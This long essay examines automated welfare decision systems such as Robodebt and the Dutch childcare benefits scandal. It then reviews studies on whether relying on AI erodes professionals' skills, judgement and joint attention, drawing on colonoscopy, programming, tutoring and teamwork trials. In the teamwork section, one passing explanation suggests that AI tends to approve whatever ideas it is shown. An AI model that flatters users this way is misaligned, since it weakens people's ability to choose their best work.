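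The authority then adopted an "all or nothing" approach. If parents had missed a signature or failed to pay part of their own contribution, it reclaimed the allowance for the entire year. For example, a mother whose childcare cost €10,000 might have received a €9,000 allowance and paid only €600 of the €1,000 she owed. She had covered 96% of the cost, so a proportionate rule would have given her 96% of the allowance and reclaimed €360. Under the authority's approach, she had to repay all €9,000, or €375 a month for two years. If she could not pay, the authority might seize her car.

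Software had a limited part in this. A risk model picked out suspicious applications, which officials then checked by hand. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, the model took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory. When officials suspected a childcare provider of fraud, they also sometimes stopped the allowance of every parent who used it before investigating any of them individually. Senior officials spoke of these groups as being 80% wrong and 20% correct, but they had no data to support those figures.

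The officials who did examine individual parents were seldom more generous. Weekly reports from one anti-fraud team show caseworkers assuming that parents were unlikely to have acted in good faith. Officials could also refuse an affordable repayment plan if they thought a parent had been malicious or grossly negligent, and they turned down about two-thirds of requests on that ground. A common reason was that the parent had reported late that childcare had stopped, and often no second official reviewed the refusal. The vague wording left officials discretion, as Crozier would have predicted, and they used it against the parents.

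### How much did automation cause?

No legislature in these cases had required the rule that caused most of the harm. Australian law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with it. The Dutch state's own lawyer advised in 2009 that the tax authority could reduce an allowance in proportion, and called the stricter reading no more than "arguable". The US Department of Labor later disallowed Michigan's averaging. Bovens and Zouridis were right that discretion would move away from front-line staff, though here senior officials seem to have used it more than programmers did. The cases also don't fit well with criticism that draws on Weber, since officials who followed the Australian statute to the letter would never have raised these debts.

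Staff did not prevent the harm when they had to apply the same rules as the software. In 2015 the Australian department ran a pilot version of Robodebt in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data if a recipient did not reply. According to the excerpts from Self Employed Australia, the pilot's results implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong. Michigan's staff took part in thousands of findings based on averaged wages. Having a person in the process helps only if they are allowed to ask for more evidence and act on it. One Australian whistleblower said officers were not allowed to check the software's results against documents people had already provided.

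Automation increased the number of doubtful debts. If 60% of reviews produce a doubtful debt, 20,000 reviews a year produce 12,000 a year, while 20,000 letters a week produce 12,000 a week. When an officer had to spend time on each file, the department had a reason to choose files carefully and did not have time to pursue weak ones. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* quotes the Royal Commission as calling the removal of human intervention "a key factor" in the harm. That is fair for Australia, but it would be much less fair for the Netherlands, where officials and judges kept the strict rule in place until late 2019.

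Governments wanted that volume for financial and political reasons. The Australian government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and talking to recipients would have reduced that saving. Making recipients disprove the debt was cheaper, but it disadvantaged anyone who had moved house or lost their records. The Dutch tax authority received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered the sum every year by reducing wrong payments. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed parliament and the courts as well as the cabinet and the agencies. Bridge Michigan reports that the share of the state's jobless residents who qualified for benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019, but Michigan had tightened its eligibility laws two years before it introduced MiDAS.

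Many people in the Australian department judged the scheme correctly but lacked the authority to stop it. Staff complained, and tribunal members set aside individual debts because income averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and carried on with the rest. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people.

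In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes how Indiana hired IBM in 2006 to modernise its welfare system. Caseworkers who had each been responsible for particular families began to work through lists of tasks, and applicants spoke to whoever answered at a call centre. A missing document or a missed call could lead to a refusal for "failure to cooperate". The state refused about a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the previous three. A recession that began during that period probably brought in more applications, so the new system may not account for the whole increase. Still, Indiana's experience suggests that people can lose out when no official knows their case, even if officials, rather than software, make the decisions.

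### The case for taking discretion away

Before computerisation, Dutch student grant officials sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis also mention a head of department who saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education. Seeing the car might have given the official useful information that software would not have had, but the car could also have belonged to a relative.

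American caseworkers did greater damage, according to Eubanks, who recounts how they used vague tests, such as whether a mother kept a "suitable home", to keep Black families off welfare before the welfare-rights movement of the 1960s. Weber thought people who feared arbitrary officials would want formal law, and the movement fought for fixed rules and fair hearings for much the same reasons. Eubanks does not want the old discretion back, but she objects that automation gives it to engineers and contractors, whom a claimant can't confront.

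Software can also apply complicated law more accurately than people do. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions in comparable agencies improved greatly when officials had full support from expert systems. Most errors arose where the software covered only part of a decision and officials relied on it too heavily, which looks like automation bias. For routine entitlements, an agency may therefore do better with software that handles the whole calculation than with software that handles only part of it.

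Data-matching, the technique behind Robodebt, can also find people who are missing out on benefits. In 2010 Louisiana used its food-stamp records to enrol more than 10,000 children in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, without asking their parents to fill in another application. The ordinary process had not reached these children, although another part of the government already knew that their families were poor. A mistake in a scheme like this mostly costs the state money, whereas the cost of a Robodebt mistake fell on somebody with little money and perhaps no payslips. Who bears the cost seems to matter more than whether software or an official made the decision.

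Governments compensating the victims have again had to choose between fixed rules and individual attention. The Dutch government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. It told the senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), that about 60% of them had received exactly that amount and that the average was about €40,400. It had paid more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, which implies a little over 40,000 recognised victims. In June 2026, NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reported on a newspaper investigation based on seven insiders and internal documents. The investigation found that at least 20,000 of the parents compensated were not really victims. At the minimum payment, those errors would have cost the treasury €600 million.

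On 23 June 2026, Australia's Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for Robodebt's victims, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The average is A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that claimants can take a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or ask for an individual assessment. Those who choose the assessment, in which a person considers how the debt affected them, will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

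## Does relying on automated advice erode the skill of judging?

An agency that takes a decision away from its officials can return it to them later only if they still know how to make it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

People who rely on a tool may lose a skill they used to have, or never learn it if they have had the tool since their first day at work. Both are forms of deskilling. Experts who keep the skill but stop using it, because they expect the tool to catch what they miss, are not deskilled. They may recover once the tool is off, while someone who never learned the skill will need training.

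The students who stopped watching their gauges in the flight simulator still knew how to read them. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a similar result from a study of 758 knowledge workers. On one complex management problem that the researchers knew was beyond the AI, people who had the AI were 19% less likely to find the solution than people who worked alone. They made worse decisions while using the tool, but nothing suggests that they had become less able to do their jobs.

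Deskilling shows up in unaided work, so Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes $K_0$ for what a person can do without the tool at the start and $K_1$ for what they can do without it after a period of use. The tool's effect is the change in its users' ability minus the change among similar people who never had it:

$$\text{effect on skill}=(K_1-K_0)_{\text{tool}}-(K_1-K_0)_{\text{no tool}}.$$

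Suppose trainees who use a tool improve from 40 to 55 on an unaided test, while trainees without it improve from 40 to 65. Both groups improved, but the tool users learned less, so the effect is −10 points. If experienced staff who use the tool fall from 80 to 72 while colleagues without it stay at 80, the effect is −8 points, and the tool users have lost some skill. Either result could also occur if the tool users did not try very hard on the second test.

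### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

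Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres installed AI in late 2021 for a trial that used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation with those done on days without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after installation, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

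Before the doctors started using the AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

The trial randomised which days had AI, but the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and other things changed between them. In January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a clinical AI researcher, suggests in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that busier, more tired doctors may have missed more adenomas. The new patients may also have had fewer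 adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues could not fully check this because they did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season also changed.

A less prominent result makes these explanations more plausible. When the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, which was also below the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had any AI. Perhaps a loss of skill lowered the rate by six points and the software raised it by three. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also have lowered the rate, whether the AI was on or off.

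About two-thirds of the fall came from five women, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates tended to fall most at the centres where they had been highest, which often happens when a high score is partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

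If the AI did cause the fall, it is unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when the AI was off, which sounds more like inattention. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping them. Data on how long the doctors spent looking at each bowel would have been useful, but the study had none.

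Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, propose that doctors shift their effort when a tool takes over part of a task. A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths may spend more time checking that the camera sees the whole bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it dangerous only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities needed when the tool is missing or wrong. The Polish team replied that its study was meant to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials were the next step.

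### Other colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors as they performed colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of the 5,013 examinations found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
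|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before using it.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish effect may therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI altogether. If so, inattention would explain it better than lost skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, is well placed to compare them.

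The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. The AI did not help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The statistics are also compatible with a fall in their rate from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The doctors in that group were also gaining experience throughout, which could hide a loss.

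At a Japanese centre, half of the colonoscopy rooms had AI for three years, and the same doctors worked with and without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* that detection without AI did not decline, and that doctors who were good at the start got better. Two British critics, Henry and East (2026), observe in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the doctors in the study found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI, and suggest that the software distracts them with trivial growths. The Japanese team answers in its *Reply to Henry and East* that these cancers averaged 20 millimetres across, too large for the software to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. Neither side has evidence that settles this, but the dispute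 is about distraction while the software is on, so it does not undermine the finding on unaided detection.

Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that earlier trials had exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors' unaided work had already got worse. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* partly answers this with a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Detection rose by 4 percentage points at American veterans' facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that did not use it, where dependence on AI cannot explain the lower rate.

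Together, these studies give little reason to think that using AI for a few months or years destroys an experienced doctor's ability to find growths. They leave open whether doctors look less carefully on days when the AI is off, which would still be bad for their patients on those days.

### Accountants who lost their software

Skill loss is more plausible after a longer period without practice. Lenharo reports a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

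This is the clearest example of people losing a skill they once had, although it comes from a single group with no comparison. It is also unsurprising, since people forget most procedures they do not use for ten years. The accountants' firm had a problem only because it stopped using the software. A profession may reasonably let some skills go, as most people have with long division, but it should probably decide which ones before anyone needs them again.

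### Learning with an assistant

Failure to learn a skill is easier to study than the loss of one, because researchers can give beginners something new and randomise who gets help. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, did this with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. They completed two tasks using a programming library that none of them knew. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant.

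In the quiz that followed, engineers who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had not. According to Anthropic, the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is worrying because people who supervise AI need to find its errors. The engineers who used AI learned less without saving a significant amount of time.

How the engineers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40% (InfoQ, 2026). But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. They also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the trial did not measure how much either group remembered a month later.

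Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomised how nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics: without AI, with a chatbot that could supply answers, or with a hint-giving tutor built on the same model. According to both Fan and Tsipursky, the chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. If students without AI had solved 40 of 100 problems correctly, those with the chatbot would have solved 59 and those with the tutor 91.

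Then the students took an exam without AI. Those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the group without AI, so the tutor had not detectably improved their mathematics, despite their strong practice scores. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both tools helped students learn.

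Other trials found that AI helped people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students who had studied with an assistant did better on a later test without it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, according to Fan. A smaller gain remained a week later. The students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores. In colonoscopy, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work than doctors who had trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

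### Why some help leaves people better off

The best evidence that workers can learn from automated advice comes from a study of customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents whose employer introduced an AI that suggested replies during live conversations. According to Tsipursky, agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. When the AI went down, agents who had been using it kept part of their gains, apparently because they had learned some of the better agents' ways of talking to customers.

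A common explanation for such differences is that people learn only when they, rather than the tool, do the thinking. Psychologists have long known that practice that feels harder often produces more lasting learning, because people better remember what they had to retrieve or correct themselves. Bastani and colleagues' trial supports this explanation, since the same model did harm when it gave answers but no detectable harm when it gave hints. Fan also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked it for solutions rather than hints.

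Customer support only partly fits this explanation, because the AI there supplied answers. But the agents still had to decide whether to send each suggestion, and then saw how the customer reacted. A student who copies a solution gets no such feedback, or gets it weeks later in an exam. The agents may also have learned from the suggestions, as an apprentice learns from watching a good colleague.

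More effort is not always better either. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, the odds that students would revise their work were about three times as high when AI feedback told them what to change as when it only prompted them to reflect. Beginners often did not know what to do with the prompts. Fan concludes that who does the thinking is a strong candidate for explaining why some results are good and others bad. This is not established, because researchers have randomised what the tool offers but never what people do with it.

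### Did anyone test judgement?

Very little of this research measures practical judgement. The colonoscopy studies measure whether doctors detect growths, not whether they make good decisions about a frail patient for whom removing a growth may be riskier than leaving it. The accountants in Rinta-Kahila's study had trouble recalling procedures. The mathematics exam used problems with known answers. The programming quiz tested understanding, though finding an unexpected error is closer to judgement than remembering a command.

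Support agents need some judgement to work out what an angry customer really wants. But issues resolved per hour is a crude measure of that judgement, because an agent could resolve more issues by handling ordinary requests faster while getting worse at unusual ones.

A more relevant trial in Fan's review had 968 people practise responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and gave advice. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. This is encouraging, because knowing what to say to a distressed person is one of the skills critics fear people will lose. But the trial measured how well people expressed empathy, and a screener must also notice when a caller needs it.

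A direct test would compare child-protection screeners who had trained with a risk score with others who had trained without one. Both groups would handle the same simulated calls with no score. In some calls, the caller would hesitate over something important, such as the cousin on the sofa, and the researchers would record which screeners asked about him. The researchers would also have to agree on what each screener should have done. Experts often disagree about this, which may be one reason researchers have preferred to study tasks with results that are easier to count, such as detecting adenomas.

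### Moral skills and managers' practical wisdom

The case that judgement itself decays rests mostly on theory, because it has not been tested directly. The best-known version is the philosopher Shannon Vallor's, in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She follows Aristotle in holding that people become wise and good by practising moral skills, such as noticing that someone is suffering and responding in a way that helps. If machines take over the situations in which people practise, people may never develop these skills or the practical wisdom that depends on them. Her examples include automated weapons, new media and robots that provide care.

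A care worker learns when to comfort a patient and when to leave him alone partly by getting it wrong. If a robot sits with patients at night, the worker gets fewer chances to learn. Vallor thought decline was avoidable and that technology could also improve people's moral skills, but that commercial and cultural pressures did not favour such improvement.

Her argument is convincing for people who get no practice at all, but most people can practise with family, friends and colleagues. Whether it applies to them depends on how far moral skills carry over from one setting to another, which is hard to know. Someone who is patient with her children may still need years at a hotline to learn how to question a frightened caller.

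Dirk Lindebaum, who earlier warned that calculation would displace other ways of deciding, has since written a paper with three colleagues on how generative AI affects managers' judgement. The University of Bath's summary, *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026), describes two opposite processes. Managers under intense time pressure use AI as a shortcut, stop asking questions and seeking other views, and gradually lose the ability to learn from experience. Managers who know they will have to justify their decisions can use it to test their own reasoning. Because AI often explains its answers badly, they have to fill the gaps themselves, which improves their judgement.

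This is a theoretical model of what might happen. Its claim about time pressure fits the experiments in which hurried people checked less. Its claim about accountability is harder to reconcile with the Allegheny screeners and Kentucky judges who seem to have deferred more because they were accountable. Lindebaum and colleagues mean people who must explain their reasoning, which differs from having to explain a departure from a score. Even then, a manager can ask a language model to write the explanation, and if it sounds good, the manager may see no obvious gap left to think about.

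Many people face both pressures at once. A hotline screener, for example, has minutes to make a decision that they may have to defend for years. It is not obvious from the model which pressure would have the stronger effect.

### Directing work one cannot do

If AI does more of the work, people may need a different skill. Rousse and Scapini call it "orchestration expertise", the ability to direct AI, judge whether its output is good enough and answer for the result, sometimes without being able to do the work themselves. They expect experienced people to acquire it by first realising that their old expertise is no longer enough, then learning through practice when they can rely on the AI, and finally asking whether the job should keep its present form.

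The main example is Maya, a pseudonym for an accountant at a restaurant chain. Her employers gave her three months to build a live revenue report in software she had never used. At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT, but it did not work. She made progress when she started asking ChatGPT which steps to take instead of telling it to do the job, and when other professionals in an online group helped her with problems the AI could not solve. She still does not understand the code as a programmer would, but after fifteen years in restaurant accounting, she notices when the AI returns a whole year's revenue instead of a few days'.

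Maya's story supports the idea that judgement in one field can help someone supervise work in another, but only where they have something to check the work against. She could use her existing accounts to check the totals, but not to check whether the code was secure or would fail the first time a restaurant closed halfway through a month.

She also formed her judgement before she used AI, and her successors may not have that chance. Rousse and Scapini cite research suggesting that firms exposed to AI are hiring fewer junior staff while senior jobs remain fairly stable, though economists dispute the cause. They build on the Dreyfus model, which holds that people become experts by handling many real cases. People usually get that experience in junior jobs. If those jobs disappear, a profession could run short of good judgement even if its existing members kept theirs. A trial that compares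 people before and after they use a tool would not detect this, because the people affected would never have been hired.

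## Do people attend to cases together less when they work with AI?

When ChatGPT could not solve a problem, Maya, the restaurant accountant, solved it by asking other professionals in an online group. If the chatbot had been slightly better, she might never have asked them, and nobody else would have thought about her report before her employers relied on it. Some critics would count that as a loss even if Maya stayed competent and the report was correct, because she and the other professionals would have stopped looking at problems together.

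### What makes attention joint

According to the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, babies begin to share attention with adults at around nine to twelve months. A baby who notices a dog looks back and forth between it and her father to check that he has seen it too. Soon she points at things she doesn't want, just so that somebody will look at them with her. Tomasello thinks language and much of human cooperation grow out of this ability.

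If the father is looking at the dog anyway, he and the baby are attending to it in parallel. What would make their attention joint is surprisingly hard to say. Suppose a hotline screener checks a file's access log and sees that her supervisor has read the note about the cousin on the sofa. The supervisor checks the log too and sees that the screener has read it. Each now knows that the other has read the note, but neither knows that the other has checked the log. The screener may conclude from the supervisor's silence that the cousin doesn't matter, while the supervisor concludes the same from hers. A second log showing who had checked the first would leave the same problem, because neither would know whether the other had checked the second. Nobody can think through an endless series of such checks, yet two people looking at the note on one monitor can easily attend to it together.

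The philosopher David Lewis's work on common knowledge suggests that when something is plainly in view of both people, each has grounds for believing every level in the series, so neither has to work through them. John Campbell, another philosopher, denies that joint attention consists of such levels. He thinks that seeing something with another person is a different kind of experience from seeing it alone, because the other person is part of the experience. On either view, two people in an office who privately check a log are not yet attending together.

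The psychologists Barbora Siposova and Malinda Carpenter proposed in 2019 that attention can be joint to different degrees. In monitoring, the lowest level, the screener notices what her supervisor is reading, but he may not know she is there. In common attention, each keeps track of what the other is attending to. In mutual attention, they also attend to each other, for example by glancing up from the screen at the same moment. In shared attention, they communicate about what they see. If one asks "Who is this cousin?" and the other answers, neither can easily claim later not to have noticed the cousin.

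People who have attended to things together can also talk about them more efficiently. The psychologist Herbert Clark used "common ground" to mean what people in a conversation take themselves to share. In 1986 he and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs asked pairs of people to arrange cards showing abstract figures. One person could see the correct order and described each figure to the other. At first, someone might describe a figure as a person ice skating with both arms stretched out in front. By the sixth round, "the ice skater" was enough, and the average description had shrunk from about 41 words to 8. Hotline staff who call a report "another custody one" rely on common ground in the same way. The phrase saves time but can stop them from noticing how this report differs from the last.

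### Why a decision might need it

Colleagues who look at a case together can correct each other's reading of it. The screener has noticed that five earlier reports all came shortly before a custody hearing. Her supervisor, reading the same list, might point out that only the latest caller went quiet when asked about a visitor. If they had submitted separate verdicts, one for a visit and one against, nobody would have considered those two facts together.

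Novices also learn what to notice this way. In 1994 the anthropologist Charles Goodwin described how archaeologists teach students to see the faint stain that a rotted wooden post leaves in the soil. The teacher draws a line around the stain with a trowel, and the student can dispute or redraw it. Both can see what the teacher is pointing at, so she does not need to put every cue into words, which Polanyi thought impossible.

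Goodwin's other example shows that people can learn to see badly by the same method. At the first trial of the Los Angeles police officers who beat Rodney King, the defence took jurors through the video almost frame by frame. An expert witness pointed out small movements of King's body as signs of aggression. The jury did not convict any of the officers.

Finally, the person affected can point out what an official has missed, provided both are looking at the same thing. If the woman who lost her job halfway through the year had gone through the fortnights with a Robodebt officer, she could have pointed to the 13 in which she earned nothing. She would also have needed an officer with the authority to change the result. Many Dutch parents got an official's attention, but it didn't help them.

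Hannah Arendt's reasons for valuing such meetings go beyond avoiding mistakes. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she compared the world people share to a table, which both connects and separates those around it. Everyone sees it from a different seat, and she thought people could be sure it was real only because others saw the same thing from elsewhere. She used the word "plurality" for the fact that many people, no two alike, inhabit the world. In her later writing on Kant, she described judging as considering a matter from other people's standpoints, including those of people who are absent. Nobody can prove a judgement the way they can prove a theorem, so the person who makes it has to try to persuade the others.

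Arendt's account of judgement supports joint attention less than it first seems to. A screener can imagine other people's standpoints alone, and a language model could suggest how the mother, the caller and the cousin might each describe the evening. But a screener who seldom hears colleagues disagree with her will probably imagine their objections badly. Arendt was also writing about citizens, not officials. She called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", so critics who apply her account to a welfare office are extending it to a place where she did not expect to find much judgement.

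### The case for judging separately

Suppose three reviewers each judge 70% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote among them will be right in

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784,$$

or about 78% of cases. If they confer first and the other two simply agree with whoever speaks first, they will be right in only 70%. People who have talked a case over feel more certain, but they may all have adopted one person's mistake.

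Talking also brings out less private information than one might hope. In a common type of experiment, researchers give some facts to everyone in a group and others to only some members, so that the group can find the best answer only by pooling them. Groups tend to spend their time on the facts everybody already had. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod reviewed 65 such studies in 2012 and found that these groups were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had every fact. A screener could therefore sit through a case meeting without mentioning the cousin.

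Offices can have both independent judgement and discussion. In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, and then many agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers. People could correct one another within their group, while the groups stayed independent. However, these questions had known answers, and everyone had the same aim in answering them.

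Software can remove the benefits of independent judgement without adding those of discussion. If three reviewers all see the same risk score before they read the file, and all follow it, their votes amount to one opinion even though they never discussed the case.

### What teams talk about when an AI joins in

In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova tested whether an AI's words and topics carry over into conversations between people. In their first experiment, 97 people, most of them students, used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers had instructed it to be warm for some participants and formal for others. For example, 35 people saw the word "sorry" in the warm version's responses, but only three saw it in the formal version's.

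Afterwards each participant talked about the work for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used. On average, each remark contained 3.00 words that the participant's own assistant had used and 2.79 that an assistant from the other group had used. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it comes to about one extra word in every five remarks. It also concerns vocabulary, and people can pick up a word without attending to anything new.

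The second experiment comes closer to measuring joint attention. Twenty teams, with 69 members in all, spent 40 minutes on video calls working out which arrangements of gems put a curse on a treasure chest. At fixed intervals they heard recorded messages that the researchers presented as coming from an AI assistant. Some gave useful hints and others were misleading or irrelevant. Just after each message, teams talked more about whatever it had mentioned than they did at other times. They did so even though they generally did not trust the assistant, and 77% of participants did not regard it as part of the team.

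Riedl and colleagues inferred what people were attending to from transcripts rather than by tracking their eyes. That seems reasonable, because people discussing the same gem are almost certainly attending to it together. The experiment shows that the assistant influenced what teams attended to, though Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably do the same. Because every team had the assistant, the experiment cannot show whether teams attend jointly more or less when they have one.

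This suggests that colleagues who see a score of 19 may talk about the family at length, but mostly about what could have raised the score. They might not mention the cousin, who isn't in any record. This danger is different from the one critics usually describe.

The assistant's manner may also affect how teammates get along. Teams said "we" least when a human-sounding voice gave them unhelpful messages. When the unhelpful voice sounded robotic, they seemed to unite against it. Only five teams used each version of the assistant, so this evidence is weak at best.

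### Replacing a colleague with an AI

Many workplaces will use AI instead of a second person. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly paired 2,234 people with either a human or an AI for 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank. Both partners could edit the text, choose pictures and send messages. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had, but nearly 95% of those working with the AI guessed correctly.

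People with an AI partner sent 62% more messages than people with a human partner, and a larger share of their messages were about the task and a smaller share social. They left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with an average of 50% in human pairs, which is true by definition. They mostly gave the AI instructions, whereas two people might debate whether blue or green would look better and agree to try both.

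The people with AI partners each produced 50% more advertisements, with better text but worse pictures. Their advertisements also resembled one another more. When the researchers ran about 2,000 advertisements on the social network X, the two groups' work performed about equally well.

The number of messages is a poor measure of joint attention here because each person in the AI condition worked without a human partner. Ju and Aral therefore measured what happens when an employer replaces a colleague with AI, not whether colleagues attend to things together less when both have AI. In the human pairs, people who sent a larger share of social messages also made more advertisements. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to dismiss small talk as wasted time.

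In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) had 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble develop ideas for their own business units, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair combined a technical specialist with someone from the commercial side. The table shows how expert evaluators rated the ideas, in standard deviations above the average for people who worked alone without AI.

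| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, and when people had AI, a second person added almost nothing to average quality. A manager who looked only at these averages would have little reason to pay two people to work together. But pairs with AI seemed more likely than individuals with AI to produce a solution in the top tenth.

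The exercise also tested judgement in a small way, since everyone wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that pairs without AI picked their own best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI. Choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time. One proposed explanation is that a human partner raises objections, while AI tends to approve of whatever it is shown. Another is that people know less about the strengths of ideas they did not fully think up themselves. People who worked alone without AI also seem to have chosen better than people with AI, so conversation with a partner cannot be the whole explanation. People with AI still ended up with better ideas, because AI had improved all the ideas they chose from.

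AI may even have made some conversations more equal. Pairs without it tended to produce clearly technical or clearly commercial solutions, perhaps because one partner dominated, while pairs with it produced more balanced ones. But the researchers rated the solutions and did not measure who attended to what.

Requiring people to use AI together is not an obvious remedy. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied 388 employees of a large American retailer who all had the same AI tool. Pairs who had to follow a protocol for using it jointly wrote far fewer documents, and worse ones, than those who used it as they liked. The protocol may just have been clumsy, but the result shows that making people share a screen doesn't necessarily improve their work.

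### Do people stop asking one another?

In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who use AI still want their colleagues' help. They asked 248 American office workers to imagine preparing a presentation due the same day. In some scenarios, but not others, the worker had used AI for part of the task. Participants then rated how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback.

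On a scale from 1 to 5, these ratings were 0.24 points lower on average when the worker had used AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, followed by checking finished work, at 0.26. It was small enough to be due to chance when people wanted reassurance or were looking up a fact. Whether the AI assisted with the task or did it outright made no significant difference, and neither did giving it access to company documents.

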